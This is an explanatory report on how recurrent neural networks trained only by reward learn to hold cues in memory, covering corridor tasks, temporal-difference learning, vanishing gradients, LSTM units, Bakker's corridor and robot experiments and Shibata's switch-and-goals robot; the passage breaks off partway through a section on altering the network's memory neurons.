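# How recurrent networks trained only by reward learn to remember, and to go back and check

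## Why an agent needs memory, and how reward can train it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well things turn out. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) contrasts it with supervised learning, where the learner gets explicit demonstrations. A reward contains far less information than a demonstration. An agent that gets a reward of 0 after a hundred actions isn't told which action was bad or what would have been better.

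An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the simplest case, the policy depends only on the present input. This is enough for noughts and crosses, where the board shows everything that matters. Under partial observability, the present input does not contain everything needed to choose the best action. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (Heess, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who needs the information on a way sign passed ten minutes ago.

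A recurrent neural network offers a way round this. It carries activity, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so past inputs can affect later outputs. Such a network can in principle remember, but its connections must be set so that it remembers the useful part of the past. Since Bram Bakker's corridor experiments of 2001, researchers have tried using reward to set them. Hiroki Utsunomiya and Katsunari Shibata did so in 2008. Shibata (2017) recalls in *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that their agent went back to check an earlier stage of its task when the result was unexpected.

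### A corridor with a cue at the start

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor and sees a cue pointing left or right with equal probability. The cue disappears, and the agent walks fifty steps through cells that all look alike until it reaches a junction. It gets a reward of 1 if it turns the way the cue pointed and 0 otherwise.

An agent without memory receives the same input at the junction after either cue, so its probability of turning left, *p*, is the same in both cases. It is correct with probability *p* after a left cue and 1 − *p* after a right cue, which makes its average success ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. Training can change *p*, but the average doesn't depend on *p*, so the agent stays at half however long it trains.

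*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for its version of the task: the best memoryless policy has an expected return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy with memory. Experiments in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) found a similar gap. Every agent with a memory scored 1.000 on such a maze, and the version with its memory removed scored 0.486 less. The gap can be larger on other tasks. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1994 proof by Satinder Singh and co-workers that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history.

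The argument for one half holds only if the input at the junction is the same in both cases. In a wide corridor, an agent could hug the left wall after a left cue and the right wall after a right cue, then work out the answer from its position at the end. The cue would then be stored in the environment instead of the network. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) used this kind of storage deliberately in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Their agent sets memory bits through its actions and then sees them as part of its input.

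A narrow corridor is also a good test of memory because an agent can only succeed more than half the time by using the cue. On many other tasks, a recurrent network can score well for reasons that have little to do with memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, compared agents on simulated walking robots and similar bodies. More often than not, recurrent agents with part of the input missing beat memoryless agents that had all of it.

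### How a reward at the junction changes what happened at the cue

The smallest recurrent network, which *On the biological plausibility of orthogonal initialisation for solving gradient instability* (2022) uses as its starting point, has one hidden unit with a connection back to itself. Stripped of everything inessential, its activity *h* follows

*h*(now) = *w* · *h*(before) + *u* · *x*(now).

Let the input *x* be +1 for a right cue, −1 for a left cue and 0 in the corridor. The weight *u* sets how strongly the network writes the cue into its hidden state *h*, and *w* sets how much of that state survives each step. At the junction, the network turns right with probability σ(*v* · *h*), where *v* is a third weight and the logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network solves the task when *w* = 1 and *u* and *v* are large and positive, and training has to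 find such values from the rewards.

The first step is to turn a bare reward into a measure of surprise. For this the agent keeps a running prediction *V* of the reward still to come, and after each step computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward just received and γ, the discount, is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the agent has succeeded half the time and predicts 0.5 at the junction. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk, so there is no later reward to add and δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5. A wrong turn gives δ = 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

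In an actor-critic, one output of the learning system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) makes the predictions. The same error, δ, trains both. The critic moves its prediction towards what happened. According to *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming* (2019), a positive error strengthens the actor's tendency to choose the action just taken, and a negative error weakens it.

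Errors also arise in the corridor, where there is no reward. If the critic predicts 0.40 in the last cell and 0.50 at the junction, then with γ = 0.99 the step between them yields δ = 0.495 − 0.40 = +0.095, and the prediction for the last cell goes up. Over repeated walks, the effect of the reward spreads back along the corridor, one cell at a time in the simplest version of the method. This can happen too slowly or stall. In *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, Todd, Niv and Cohen trained an actor-critic on a symbol task in which the correct response depends on two earlier symbols. With purely step-by-step errors, it did only slightly better than the best policy without working memory. It reached optimal behaviour once they added an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent choices that lets one error adjust many of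 them.

Temporal-difference errors evaluate actions, however, and the agent's action at the cue, walking forward, was correct. The outcome fifty steps later depended on how the network changed its hidden state when the cue appeared. Backpropagation through time trains this change by treating the walk as one deep network, with a layer for each time step and the same weights in every layer, and carrying the error signal back from the last layer to the first.

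For the one-unit network the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the cue was right, the agent turned right, and δ = +0.5. Let *P* be the probability the network gave to that turn. Then training changes the two weights in proportion to

- δ · (1 − *P*) · *h*(junction), for the reading weight *v*;
- δ · (1 − *P*) · *v* · *w*⁵⁰ · *x*(cue), for the writing weight *u*.

The second line shows how a reward can reach back to the cue. The signal starts as the surprise at the junction, passes through the reading weight and then through the self-connection once for each of the fifty steps, and arrives at the input from when the agent saw the sign. With *u* = *v* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this single success raises *u* by about 0.011, one of the thousands of small updates that make up the training. A wrong turn also raises *u*, because a negative error on the wrong action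 favours the other action.

Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, write out the general rule for a network of any size. A weight affects the present hidden state directly, and also through the previous hidden state, which it affected in turn:

d*h*(*t*)/d*W* = ∂*h*(*t*)/∂*W* + ∂*h*(*t*)/∂*h*(*t*−1) · d*h*(*t*−1)/d*W*.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives a sum with one term for every past step, each multiplied by all the step-to-step factors between then and now. The procedure must store every input and hidden state of the walk, so longer corridors require more storage. Many experimenters therefore trace the error back only a fixed number of steps. If they stop after twenty steps and the cue was fifty steps back, the error at the junction can't directly change how the network stores the cue.

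### Why the signal fades, and two remedies

The result of that calculation depends on *w*⁵⁰. With a self-connection of 0.9, *w*⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so the same success that raised *u* by 0.011 now raises it by only about 0.00006. With a self-connection of 1.0, the signal keeps its full size, and with one slightly above 1.0, it grows exponentially.

| Self-connection | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
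|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0000000007 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 190 million |

In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio count these vanishing and exploding gradients among the main reasons recurrent networks are hard to train. A network with many units has a matrix of weights instead of the single *w*, but repeated multiplication has the same effect. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) describes a second cause of vanishing gradients. The signal is also multiplied by the slope of each unit's squashing function, and the usual functions are nearly flat over most of their range. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so even a logistic unit with a self-connection of 1.0 loses at least three quarters of the signal at every step.

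The fading works in both directions. In the one-unit network, *w*⁵⁰ is also the fraction of the cue left in the hidden state when the agent reaches the junction. With a self-connection of 0.9, almost none of the cue remains for the actor to use, and the learning signal is too weak to correct much.

One remedy is to use units designed to hold their value. The best known is the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Its core is a memory cell with a connection to itself, and *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that this connection's weight stays fixed at one. The cell has gates, which are small units with their own learned weights that each produce a number between 0 and 1. Le, Jaitly and Hinton describe the gates' roles in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified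 Linear Units* (2015). An input gate controls when new input may add to the cell, an output gate controls when the cell may influence the output, and a forget gate, added later, controls how fast the stored value decays. In the corridor, a well-trained LSTM would open the input gate at the cue, shut it for fifty steps while the forget gate prevents decay, and open the output gate at the junction. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, introduced in 2014, works on the same principle with fewer gates.

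The gates have to learn all this from the same rewards, so an untrained LSTM can preserve information but has not learned what to store. Even so, its design makes a large difference. Heess and colleagues trained actor-critic agents to swing up a pole of unknown length on a cart, without any measurement of speed, in episodes of 350 steps. The LSTM agent solved the task every time, a plain recurrent network did considerably less well, and an agent with no recurrence failed entirely. Gates also help with forgetting. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), corridors were chained together so that the agent had to replace an old cue with a new one. An LSTM agent succeeded completely on most of these tasks, while a memoryless network failed on those that clearly required rewriting.

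The other remedy keeps the network plain and chooses its starting weights carefully. Le and colleagues initially set the matrix of feedback weights to the identity matrix, so each unit starts with a connection of 1.0 to itself and none to the other units. At every step the network copies its previous state, adds the effect of the new input and replaces negative values with zero. Without input, the state stays the same indefinitely, and the error signal keeps its size as it travels back through the steps. Their tests used labelled answers rather than rewards, but they isolate the memory problem. In one test, the network had to classify handwritten digits after receiving the 784 pixels of each image one at a time. It got 3% wrong, compared with 34% for an LSTM that Le and colleagues say they tuned only lightly.

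Shibata's group uses the same idea in networks trained by reward, with feedback weights that make the step from one state to the next equal or close to the identity "when being linearly approximated". That qualification matters for squashing units. A logistic unit, for example, has a slope of 0.25 at its midpoint, so it needs a self-connection of 4, not 1, to pass small changes on at full size. On speech recognition, where only the recent past matters, Le and colleagues found that starting from the identity slowed learning and sometimes made it diverge, probably because the network kept adding up old input that it had difficulty forgetting.

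### Storing and using depend on each other

To learn to remember the cue, the agent needs a signal that survives fifty steps, but that is not enough. The success rate of the one-unit network is σ(*u* · *v* · *w*⁵⁰), so changing the writing weight *u* affects the reward only if the reading weight *v* is nonzero, and vice versa. With both at 0.1 and a perfect self-connection (*w* = 1), the agent turns correctly in 50.25% of walks, barely better than chance, so the reward provides only a weak training signal for memory.

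Todd and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and show how it worsens with distance. At each step, their agent decides whether to keep an item in memory or overwrite it. Before training, these decisions are close to random, and the chance that the cue is still in memory when the agent needs it falls geometrically with the delay. An agent that keeps the item with probability 0.9 at each step still has it after fifty steps in about one of every two hundred walks. In the other walks, it reaches the junction without the cue, and whatever it learns there about turning left or right is noise.

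Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that an agent can settle on a worse policy even when its memory is large enough for the best one. They also trained LSTM agents on two small grid tasks designed to test memory, and around half of the runs converged to poor policies. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (Geiger and Eloy, 2021) compared a memory that the agent could organise freely with a rigid one that held its last few actions and rewards. The free memory was far better in theory, but agents trained from a random start did very poorly with it and significantly better with the rigid one.

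An agent that learns to use memory usually does so because either writing to memory or reading from it is already in place. Small random starting weights happen to leave a trace of the cue in the hidden state, and near-identity feedback preserves that trace until the junction, so training can begin with reading. Elsayed and colleagues went further with a network that writes every input into memory by a fixed rule and learns mainly how to read. In one maze, the agent first saw several symbols, each paired with left or right, and was then asked about one of them. It succeeded more than 99% of the time with two, four and eight pairs. A comparison network without the fixed writing rule solved the single-pair version, but its success rate fell to 84% with two pairs, 67% with four and 63% with eight.

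The critic can also help train memory when it shares a hidden layer with the actor. Suppose an untrained agent turns left in 80% of walks, whatever the cue. Its average reward is 0.8 after a left cue and 0.2 after a right cue, so the critic can learn to use a stored cue to improve its predictions before the actor has learned to use it.

Remembering the cue is also a separate problem from working out which earlier action deserves credit for a reward. Ni and colleagues used two mazes to distinguish them. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue where it starts. LSTM agents began to falter when the cue lay 250 steps back, while transformers, which consult a stored window of past inputs instead of a carried state, coped with 1,500. In the active maze, the agent must first take one step away from the junction to see the cue. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. The transformers could remember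 cues from much further back, so they failed because they could not link that first step to a reward 250 steps later.

### What "reward alone" means

In this report, training by reward alone means that the only task signal is a number for good or bad outcomes, with no labels for what to remember and no added prediction task. This definition allows a critic, which predicts only reward, but excludes a second output trained to name the cue or forecast the next camera image. Shibata describes his group's memory experiments as learning "almost only from a reward at each goal and punishment". The "almost" is apt, because an experiment can meet the definition and still give the network a good deal of help.

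Designers often build some of the desired behaviour into the reward by adding small rewards or penalties along the way, which is called reward shaping. In the mazes of Ni and colleagues, the agent gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind a steady pace towards the junction. They say they did this to separate memory from other difficulties, but an agent trained this way has not learned from the final reward that it should walk down the corridor.

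The designer also chooses the sensors. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), the agent senses the maze only through four possible observations. Finding the cue among four symbols is much easier than finding it in a camera image, where a network must also learn which of several thousand pixels matter.

The way the agent explores is easier to miss. In the same study, as in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021), the agent explores by moving right, towards the junction, half the time and in each of the other three directions one time in six. The authors say they do this to speed up training. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, such an agent needs about 150 steps on average to reach the end of a fifty-cell corridor, compared with about 5,100 for one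 that picks all four directions equally often.

The network's starting conditions can also help it remember before reward has taught it anything. The second of those studies "warms up" a network before any task training so that it has several stable states to settle into, which it can use to store information. Gates and near-identity weights have a similar effect. The network must still learn that the cue matters and which way to turn after it. But if it retains most of its input from the first walk, it doesn't have to learn to hold on to information. Success in the corridor is then evidence that reward taught it what to pick out and how to act on it, but much weaker evidence that reward taught it to remember.

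## Remembering a sign seen at the start of a corridor

Researchers had been training recurrent networks by reward for about a decade when Bram Bakker published *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* in 2001. Jürgen Schmidhuber had tried two designs in 1990 and 1991. In one, a recurrent network estimates future reward directly. In the other, a network first learns to predict what the environment will do, and the agent learns its actions through that model. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin and Tom Mitchell compared both kinds of network with a fixed window of recent inputs. Kaelbling's *Finite-history-window Approach* reports that the window method learned to balance a pole. But a window of ten inputs doesn't include a sign seen fifty steps ago, and the recurrent designs were slow to learn. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* lists Lin's recurrent network among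 several methods whose main disadvantage was that they needed a very large number of training steps.

Bakker chose the direct design, partly because a network without a predictive model can ignore anything irrelevant to reward. This choice also means the network is trained by reward alone.

### The task and the learning rule

The agent starts at the western end of a corridor and can step north, east, south or west. It senses three numbers in each cell. At the start they are either 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 0, and this sign shows which way to turn at the junction. Every corridor cell gives 1, 0, 1, and the junction gives 0, 1, 0. A correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one earns −0.1, and either ends the episode. Standing still also earns −0.1.

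The coding helps the network somewhat, because the middle number is 1 at the sign and at the junction and 0 everywhere in between. A gate that follows this number will let in the sign and block the input from the corridor.

Bakker used advantage learning, which needs only one network instead of an actor and a critic. The network outputs a value for each of the four actions, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. That highest value also serves as *V*, the prediction of reward to come. After each step, training moves the output for the chosen action towards

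*V*(now) + δ/κ, where δ is the temporal-difference error.

If κ is 1, this is Q-learning, the standard way to learn the values of actions. Bakker set κ to 0.1, which makes the drop in value for every bad step ten times larger. Suppose *V* is 2.00 in some corridor cell and γ is 0.98. A step forward leads to a cell worth 2.04, so δ is zero and the step has a value of 2.00. A step back leads to a cell worth 1.96, so δ = 0.98 × 1.96 − 2.00 = −0.08. Q-learning would value the backward step at 1.92, and noise could easily hide such a small difference while the network is still learning. Advantage learning values the backward step at about 1.2.

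Exploration also needed special treatment, because an agent that wanders makes every walk different, which obscures the link between the sign and the reward. Bakker therefore trained a second network, without memory, to predict the size of the temporal-difference errors that follow each observation. The larger the predicted error, the more randomly the agent acts, so it learns to walk steadily through the corridor and experiment at the junction. In preliminary trials described in Bakker's doctoral thesis, *The State of Mind* (2004), an agent with a fixed level of randomness performed very poorly. Nielsen (2006) also found a clear advantage to directing exploration this way in *Solving POMDP with Reinforcement Learning and Extended Long Short-Term Memory*. The second network learns only from reward errors and has no connection to the memory cells, so the training still counts as reward alone.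 But the agent would probably not have learned to remember the sign if it had explored in the ordinary way.

### Results at different corridor lengths

Bakker tried ten corridor lengths between 5 and 70 steps, with ten runs at each. A run counted as a success if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time while still exploring. In practice, such an agent was always right once it stopped exploring. The LSTM network, which had three memory cells, succeeded in all ten runs at every length up to 50. Its success rate gradually declined at 60 and 70.

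Two other systems used the same learning rule and exploration method, and differed only in their memory. One was an Elman network, a plain recurrent network, trained with backpropagation through time. The other was a lookup table with a single memory bit that the agent could switch on and off, an approach taken from *Learning Policies with External Memory*. The LSTM network could handle much longer corridors than either of them. The memory bit did worst, even though one bit is enough to store the sign. Bakker attributes this to the table's learning rule, which does not calculate how a different setting of the bit at the start would have changed the outcome. The Elman network's rule does make this kind of calculation, but its signal fades as the corridor grows.

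In a second version of the task, the two outer numbers took new random values between 0 and 1 at every corridor step. These inputs also carry the sign, so the network could no longer succeed by holding on to everything it received. If its memory just added up the difference between the outer numbers, the sign would set the total to +1 or −1, and fifty steps of noise would then shift it by about 2.9 in a typical walk. An agent that relied on this total would turn correctly only about 64% of the time. The noise hardly affected the two recurrent networks, and the LSTM network again managed the longest corridors. Its starting design could not have kept the noise out by itself, so it must have learned to do so from reward.

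### What the memory cells did

For the thesis, Bakker recorded the activity of an LSTM network trained on the noisy corridor at a length of 50. In two of its three cells, the activity followed a different path depending on which sign the network had seen, and it still differed at the junction. The input gates of these cells were more open at the start than later, so the noise had little effect on them. The third cell's input gate never closed, and the cell filled up with irrelevant input. Its output gate stayed shut for the whole walk, which kept this input from reaching the rest of the network.

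The output gates of this network's two useful cells were open throughout the corridor, not only at the junction as in the simplest account of an LSTM in a corridor. This is probably because the network had to estimate the value of every action at every step, and these values rise as the reward gets closer. Bakker suggests that the two cells also worked as timers that tracked the distance to the goal.

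The recordings show that these two cells encoded which sign the network had seen, but not how much the turn depended on either cell. The turn must have depended on the hidden state as a whole, because the input at the junction is the same after both signs.

In another corridor task, the agent had to compare what it had seen as well as remember it. It walked past a row of marks on the north side, then one on the south side, and had to turn north only if the two rows had the same number of marks. The corridor's length varied from 4 to 40. All ten LSTM runs learned the task, after about 3.5 million steps on average, with the help of extra connections that let the gates read the cells' contents directly. An Elman network and a table with five memory bits never did significantly better than chance.

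The LSTM's cells had become counters that went up for marks on one side and down for marks on the other. They still worked in corridors of up to 100 steps, where the agent made no mistakes when the rows were equal and most of its mistakes when they were nearly equal. This is better evidence that reward can shape memory, because the agent could not solve the task by remembering only the first input. A memory cell adds up its inputs by design, which makes counting fairly easy to learn, but training had to make the two kinds of mark count in opposite directions.

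Bakker also trained the LSTM network in a simulated office with unreliable sensors, where one room looked just like the room with the goal. In seven of ten runs, the network learned to reach the goal in at least 90% of attempts. The trained agent often checked the wrong room first. When it found no reward there, it went more or less directly to the correct room, usually without entering another. An agent without memory could not have done this, because it would have had no record of having tried the first room.

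### A robot that remembers events

A robot's sensors may take twenty readings a second, so a ten-second drive produces 200 inputs, well beyond the 50 to 70 steps Bakker's network could manage. In 2002, Bakker, Fredrik Linåker and Schmidhuber presented a way to shorten the delay. Bakker's thesis describes how it works on a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot with eight proximity sensors and two light sensors.

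Before any training by reward, a separate system learns to divide the sensor stream into events:

1. It averages the last few readings to reduce noise.
2. It compares the average with a list of stored patterns. If the readings are steady and unlike any pattern on the list, it adds them as a new one.
3. It finds the closest pattern, and passes on an event only when this pattern changes.

A long stretch of corridor therefore becomes a single event, however many readings the robot takes on the way. The LSTM network receives one input for each event and chooses one of three hand-written behaviours: following the corridor, the left wall or the right wall. The chosen behaviour steers the robot until the next event.

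In a T-shaped maze with a light as the road sign, only two events separated the sign from the junction. All ten runs found the best policy, after 19,082 training steps on average. In a larger maze, with six events between the sign and the final junction, all ten runs also succeeded but took 7.3 million steps on average. Part of this increase must come from the extra junctions and longer routes, so it doesn't measure the effect of the longer delay alone.

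Reward alone did not produce these results. The event system learned without reward, and it gave the sign its own input unit before the LSTM network began training. The network then learned from reward which of a handful of events to remember and which way to turn. Reward did not teach the robot to find the sign among ten noisy sensor readings, or to steer. Bakker acknowledges that if the event system puts two situations that look alike into one class, the network receives the same input for both, even when the difference matters for the reward.

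Bakker, Zhumatiy and colleagues (2003), in *A robot that reinforcement-learns to identify and memorize important previous observations*, applied the approach to a real robot. Their LSTM network also received extracted events instead of raw sensor readings. The robot explored online, but the network learned its policy offline, since a real robot can't drive for millions of training steps. They present the experiment as showing that the method is feasible. Two kinds of learning together identify the important observations, with event extraction picking out the candidates and reward learning selecting the important ones.

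### How long a delay can be

Bakker attributes the decline after 50 steps in the corridor to the conditions of learning from reward. The memory cell was not the limit, since by 2001 LSTM networks trained on labelled answers could bridge delays of more than 1,000 steps in some tasks. An agent learning from reward produces its own inputs by acting, so its early walks are long and irregular. Its training targets keep changing because they include its own predictions. It also receives an error at every step, while most of the supervised tasks with very long delays gave errors at only a few. A variant of the task supports this explanation, as the network easily handled delays of over 100 steps when Bakker fixed the route to the junction and left only the final turn to be learned.

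Networks can learn to remember across much longer delays if remembering for even a short time helps. In Bakker's version of pole balancing, an input shows for the first 50 steps whether the controls are normal or reversed, and then goes blank. An untrained agent soon drops the pole, so remembering the setting for even a few more steps postpones the penalty. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely with both settings, and the other eight kept it up for hundreds or thousands of steps. An Elman network managed only the first 50 steps. In the corridor, by contrast, an agent that forgets the sign one step before the junction does no better than one that forgets it at once. The pole is a less strict test of memory, though, because a network that keeps track of its own pushes could work out the setting again from how the cart responds.

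Nielsen repeated Bakker's experiment and found that the corridor limit of 70 steps also depended on tuning and could go much higher. Eligibility traces made no difference or did harm, although Bakker had found them very useful for Elman networks in another maze. An LSTM's error signal already reaches far back through its cells, so the traces may add little. *Recurrent policy gradients* (2010) reported better results on the T-maze than other reinforcement learning methods. Its recurrent network learned action probabilities directly instead of choosing actions from estimated values.

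In 2023, the LSTM agents of Ni and colleagues began to falter at 250 steps. That figure isn't directly comparable with Bakker's 50, because Ni and colleagues also penalized their agents for falling behind. By 2026, some tests also varied what the agent had to remember. Elsayed and colleagues increased the number of symbols, and the chained corridors in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* required the agent to replace one cue with another.

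## A robot that learns what to remember on the way to its goal

In Bakker's robot experiments, one system picked events out of the sensor stream, an LSTM network decided how to respond, and hand-written behaviours steered the robot. Katsunari Shibata, an engineer at Oita University in Japan, has argued since the 1990s against dividing the work like this, and wants a single network to learn everything between the sensors and the motors. In 2008, Hiroki Utsunomiya and Shibata tried this with a simulated robot that had to pick up a signal at a switch and remember it on the way to one of two goals. When they altered the neurons that seemed to hold the signal, the robot changed its behaviour.

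### The case against designing modules

In *ニューラルネットを用いた強化学習で、どこまで高次機能の創発が説明できるかへの挑戦* (2011), the final report on a four-year research grant, Shibata writes that engineers usually build a capable robot by splitting the job into modules for recognition, planning and control, and programming each one separately. They therefore have to decide what information passes between the modules. In 2017, Shibata argued that nobody can decide this without first understanding the whole function, so designers fall back on a simple scheme fixed in advance.

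Shibata blames these schemes for two old problems in artificial intelligence. The frame problem is how to specify beforehand which facts will matter in a situation, and the symbol grounding problem is how to connect a program's symbols to the things they stand for.

The argument is strongest for what Shibata calls higher functions, such as memory and prediction. A recognition module takes input from the sensors and a control module sends output to the motors, but it is much less clear what should go into a memory module or come out of it. A designer who specifies this in advance decides what is worth remembering, so the robot doesn't have to learn it.

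Shibata sees the same division in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Researchers speak of a "state space" and an "action space", and the agent learns only which action to take in each state. Something else must convert sensor signals into states and convert actions into motor commands, as in Bakker's robot.

Labels supplied by people can also constrain what a network learns, so Shibata prefers to train it by reward. Shibata, Okabe and Ito (2001) fed raw visual signals into a layered network and trained it this way, so that a simulated robot learned recognition and movement together. Adding recurrent connections lets such a network learn to remember as well. Shibata and Goto (2017), in *Significance of Function Emergence Approach based on End-to-end Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers need to give up the division into modules as well as adopt deep learning.

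As support, Shibata cites image and speech recognition, where networks that learned more of the task for themselves overtook systems with hand-designed parts. But those networks learned from labelled examples. Learning to see, remember and steer from a single reward number is much harder, and modules such as Bakker's event system can make it easier. The switch experiment can show that a network manages a small task without such help, but not that this is the better way to build a robot, because the grant report doesn't compare it with a modular design.

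### The switch and the two goals

Shibata had planned to put a real robot with a camera in a maze of several rooms, to see whether its network would learn to represent which room it was in. The robot kept breaking down and the group never managed to set up the maze, so they used a simulation instead.

In the simulated task, the robot has to drive over a switch to get a signal indicating one of two goals, and it gets a reward if it then goes to that goal. Shibata reports that the robot learned to do this even when the starting point, switch and goals changed position, so it had not just memorised one route.

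*Contextual Behaviors and Internal Representations Acquired by Reinforcement Learning* (Utsunomiya and Shibata, 2009), the published version of their 2008 conference paper, summarises the experiment in more general terms. A robot in a continuous space, with continuous movements, learned to memorise the necessary information and act on it. The grant report does not cite this paper when describing the switch task, but the two almost certainly cover the same line of experiments, because both include three kinds of hidden neuron and a robot that changes its behaviour when the experimenters manipulate those neurons. Some details of the set-up may have changed between 2008 and 2011.

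The agent in Bakker's corridor only had to remember which of two signs it had seen, but the robot has to keep track of whether it still needs to visit the switch or should be driving to goal 1 or goal 2. When it is between the switch and the goals, its sensors can give the same readings in all three cases, so no rule based only on the present input can always send it to the right place.

Neither the paper's abstract nor the grant report gives the robot's sensors, the size of the field, the number of neurons, the amounts of reward and punishment, the length of training, or the number of training runs that succeeded. The success rate matters because the group's networks did not always learn reliably. On a simple counting task under the same grant, they hardly learned at all until Shibata added neurons that multiply their inputs, and even then only about 30% of runs succeeded. So the switch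 experiment shows that reward can produce a network that solves the task, but not how often it does.

Utsunomiya and Shibata write that nobody had applied recurrent networks and reinforcement learning to a task with both continuous states and continuous actions, or analysed the resulting internal representations in depth. The second claim depends on what counts as "in depth", because Bakker's thesis had already traced the activity of individual memory cells and their gates. But Bakker only recorded the cells, while Utsunomiya and Shibata also changed the neurons to see what the robot would do.

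### Learning to move and learning to remember

According to Shibata, the group's general method for recurrent networks combines temporal-difference errors with backpropagation through time and starts the feedback weights at or near the identity. In the group's actor-critic experiments, the actor's outputs directly set the robot's movements.

A common way to train a continuous output is to add a small random nudge to it and see whether things turn out better or worse than predicted. The training target for the output is then

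target = output + δ · nudge,

where δ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose one of the movement outputs is 0.40 and the nudge is +0.10, so the robot actually moves by 0.50. If δ is +0.5, the target is 0.45, and the robot will move slightly further next time. If δ is −0.5, the target is 0.35. Backpropagation through time then carries the difference between the output and its target back to the step when the robot crossed the switch. In this way, a reward for steering correctly can also train the network to store the signal.

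The robot must also learn to visit the switch, although the reward comes only at the goal. For this, the critic's predictions must depend on whether the robot has already been there. Suppose the correct goal gives a reward of 1 and lies thirty steps beyond the switch, and γ is 0.99. Ten steps before the switch, the robot has forty steps to go, so the right prediction is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. Ten steps after the switch, twenty steps remain, so the right prediction is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the sensor readings are the same at both points, a critic without memory has to give them the same value, which would make it a poor guide to whether the robot should approach the switch or leave it.

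Utsunomiya and Shibata emphasise that the robot learned with "no special technique other than RL and RNN" (reinforcement learning and a recurrent neural network). This is true in that nobody told the network what to store and no separate system picked out events. But if they used the group's usual near-identity weights, the network had some ability to hold information before training began.

In other tests under the grant, the exact identity was not the best starting point. The group gave networks two inputs that arrived at different times, and the correct answer was "yes" if exactly one of them was on. The networks learned better when the feedback connections between different neurons started at random values instead of zero. Shibata did not know why, or whether this would hold for other tasks.

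### Three groups of neurons

After training, the experimenters looked at the activity of the hidden neurons and found three types that seemed to help the robot remember. The grant report describes one group that represented having driven over the switch, another that represented heading for goal 1, and a third that represented heading for goal 2. If each group were simply on or off, their activity would look like this:

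| Situation | "Switch visited" group | "Goal 1" group | "Goal 2" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the switch | off | off | off |
| On the way to goal 1 | on | off → on at the switch | off |
| On the way to goal 2 | on | off | off → on at the switch |

The two goal groups encode the cue, because their activity depends on which signal the robot received. The first group only separates the part of the run before the switch from the part after it, whichever goal the robot is heading for. In principle the network could do without this group, since activity in either goal group already implies that the robot has visited the switch. It might develop anyway because the critic needs this distinction to predict reward, as in the example above.

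Shibata was particularly interested that the network had formed distinct states even though the robot's position and movements were continuous. The maze experiment was meant to produce something similar, with a state for each room. Shibata notes that a network can store a choice between two options through positive feedback, which gives it two stable states.

A single neuron is enough to show how this works. Let its activity *h* follow

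*h*(now) = tanh(*w* · *h*(before)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. With a self-connection *w* of 1, which is the near-identity starting point for this kind of neuron, an activity of 0.90 fades to about 0.17 after fifty steps. With *w* = 1.5, the neuron settles at either +0.86 or −0.86 and stays there. It also corrects small disturbances. If something pushes the activity from +0.86 down to +0.10, it climbs back to nearly +0.86 within about ten steps. If the push takes it to −0.10, it moves to −0.86 instead and stays there. Reward would only need to strengthen the self-connection moderately to turn a slowly fading trace into a lasting memory.

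Such a memory would suit the switch task, because the distance to the goal varies and the robot has to keep the signal until it gets there. It would also explain how a brief change to the neurons could alter the rest of the journey. But the grant report does not cover whether the goal groups in this network worked this way.

### Changing the memory during a run

A neuron that is active whenever the robot heads for goal 1 may have nothing to do with memory. It could be responding to the sight of goal 1 straight ahead, or reflecting a movement that other neurons have already chosen, and its activity would match the cue just as well. Moving the goals around rules out some other explanations, such as that the neuron is active whenever the robot turns left, but it doesn't rule out these two.

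The robot might also keep the signal outside the network. It could turn towards the correct goal while still on the switch, then drive towards whichever goal it is facing. Its heading would then store the signal, much as an agent in a wide corridor could store it by staying close to one wall.

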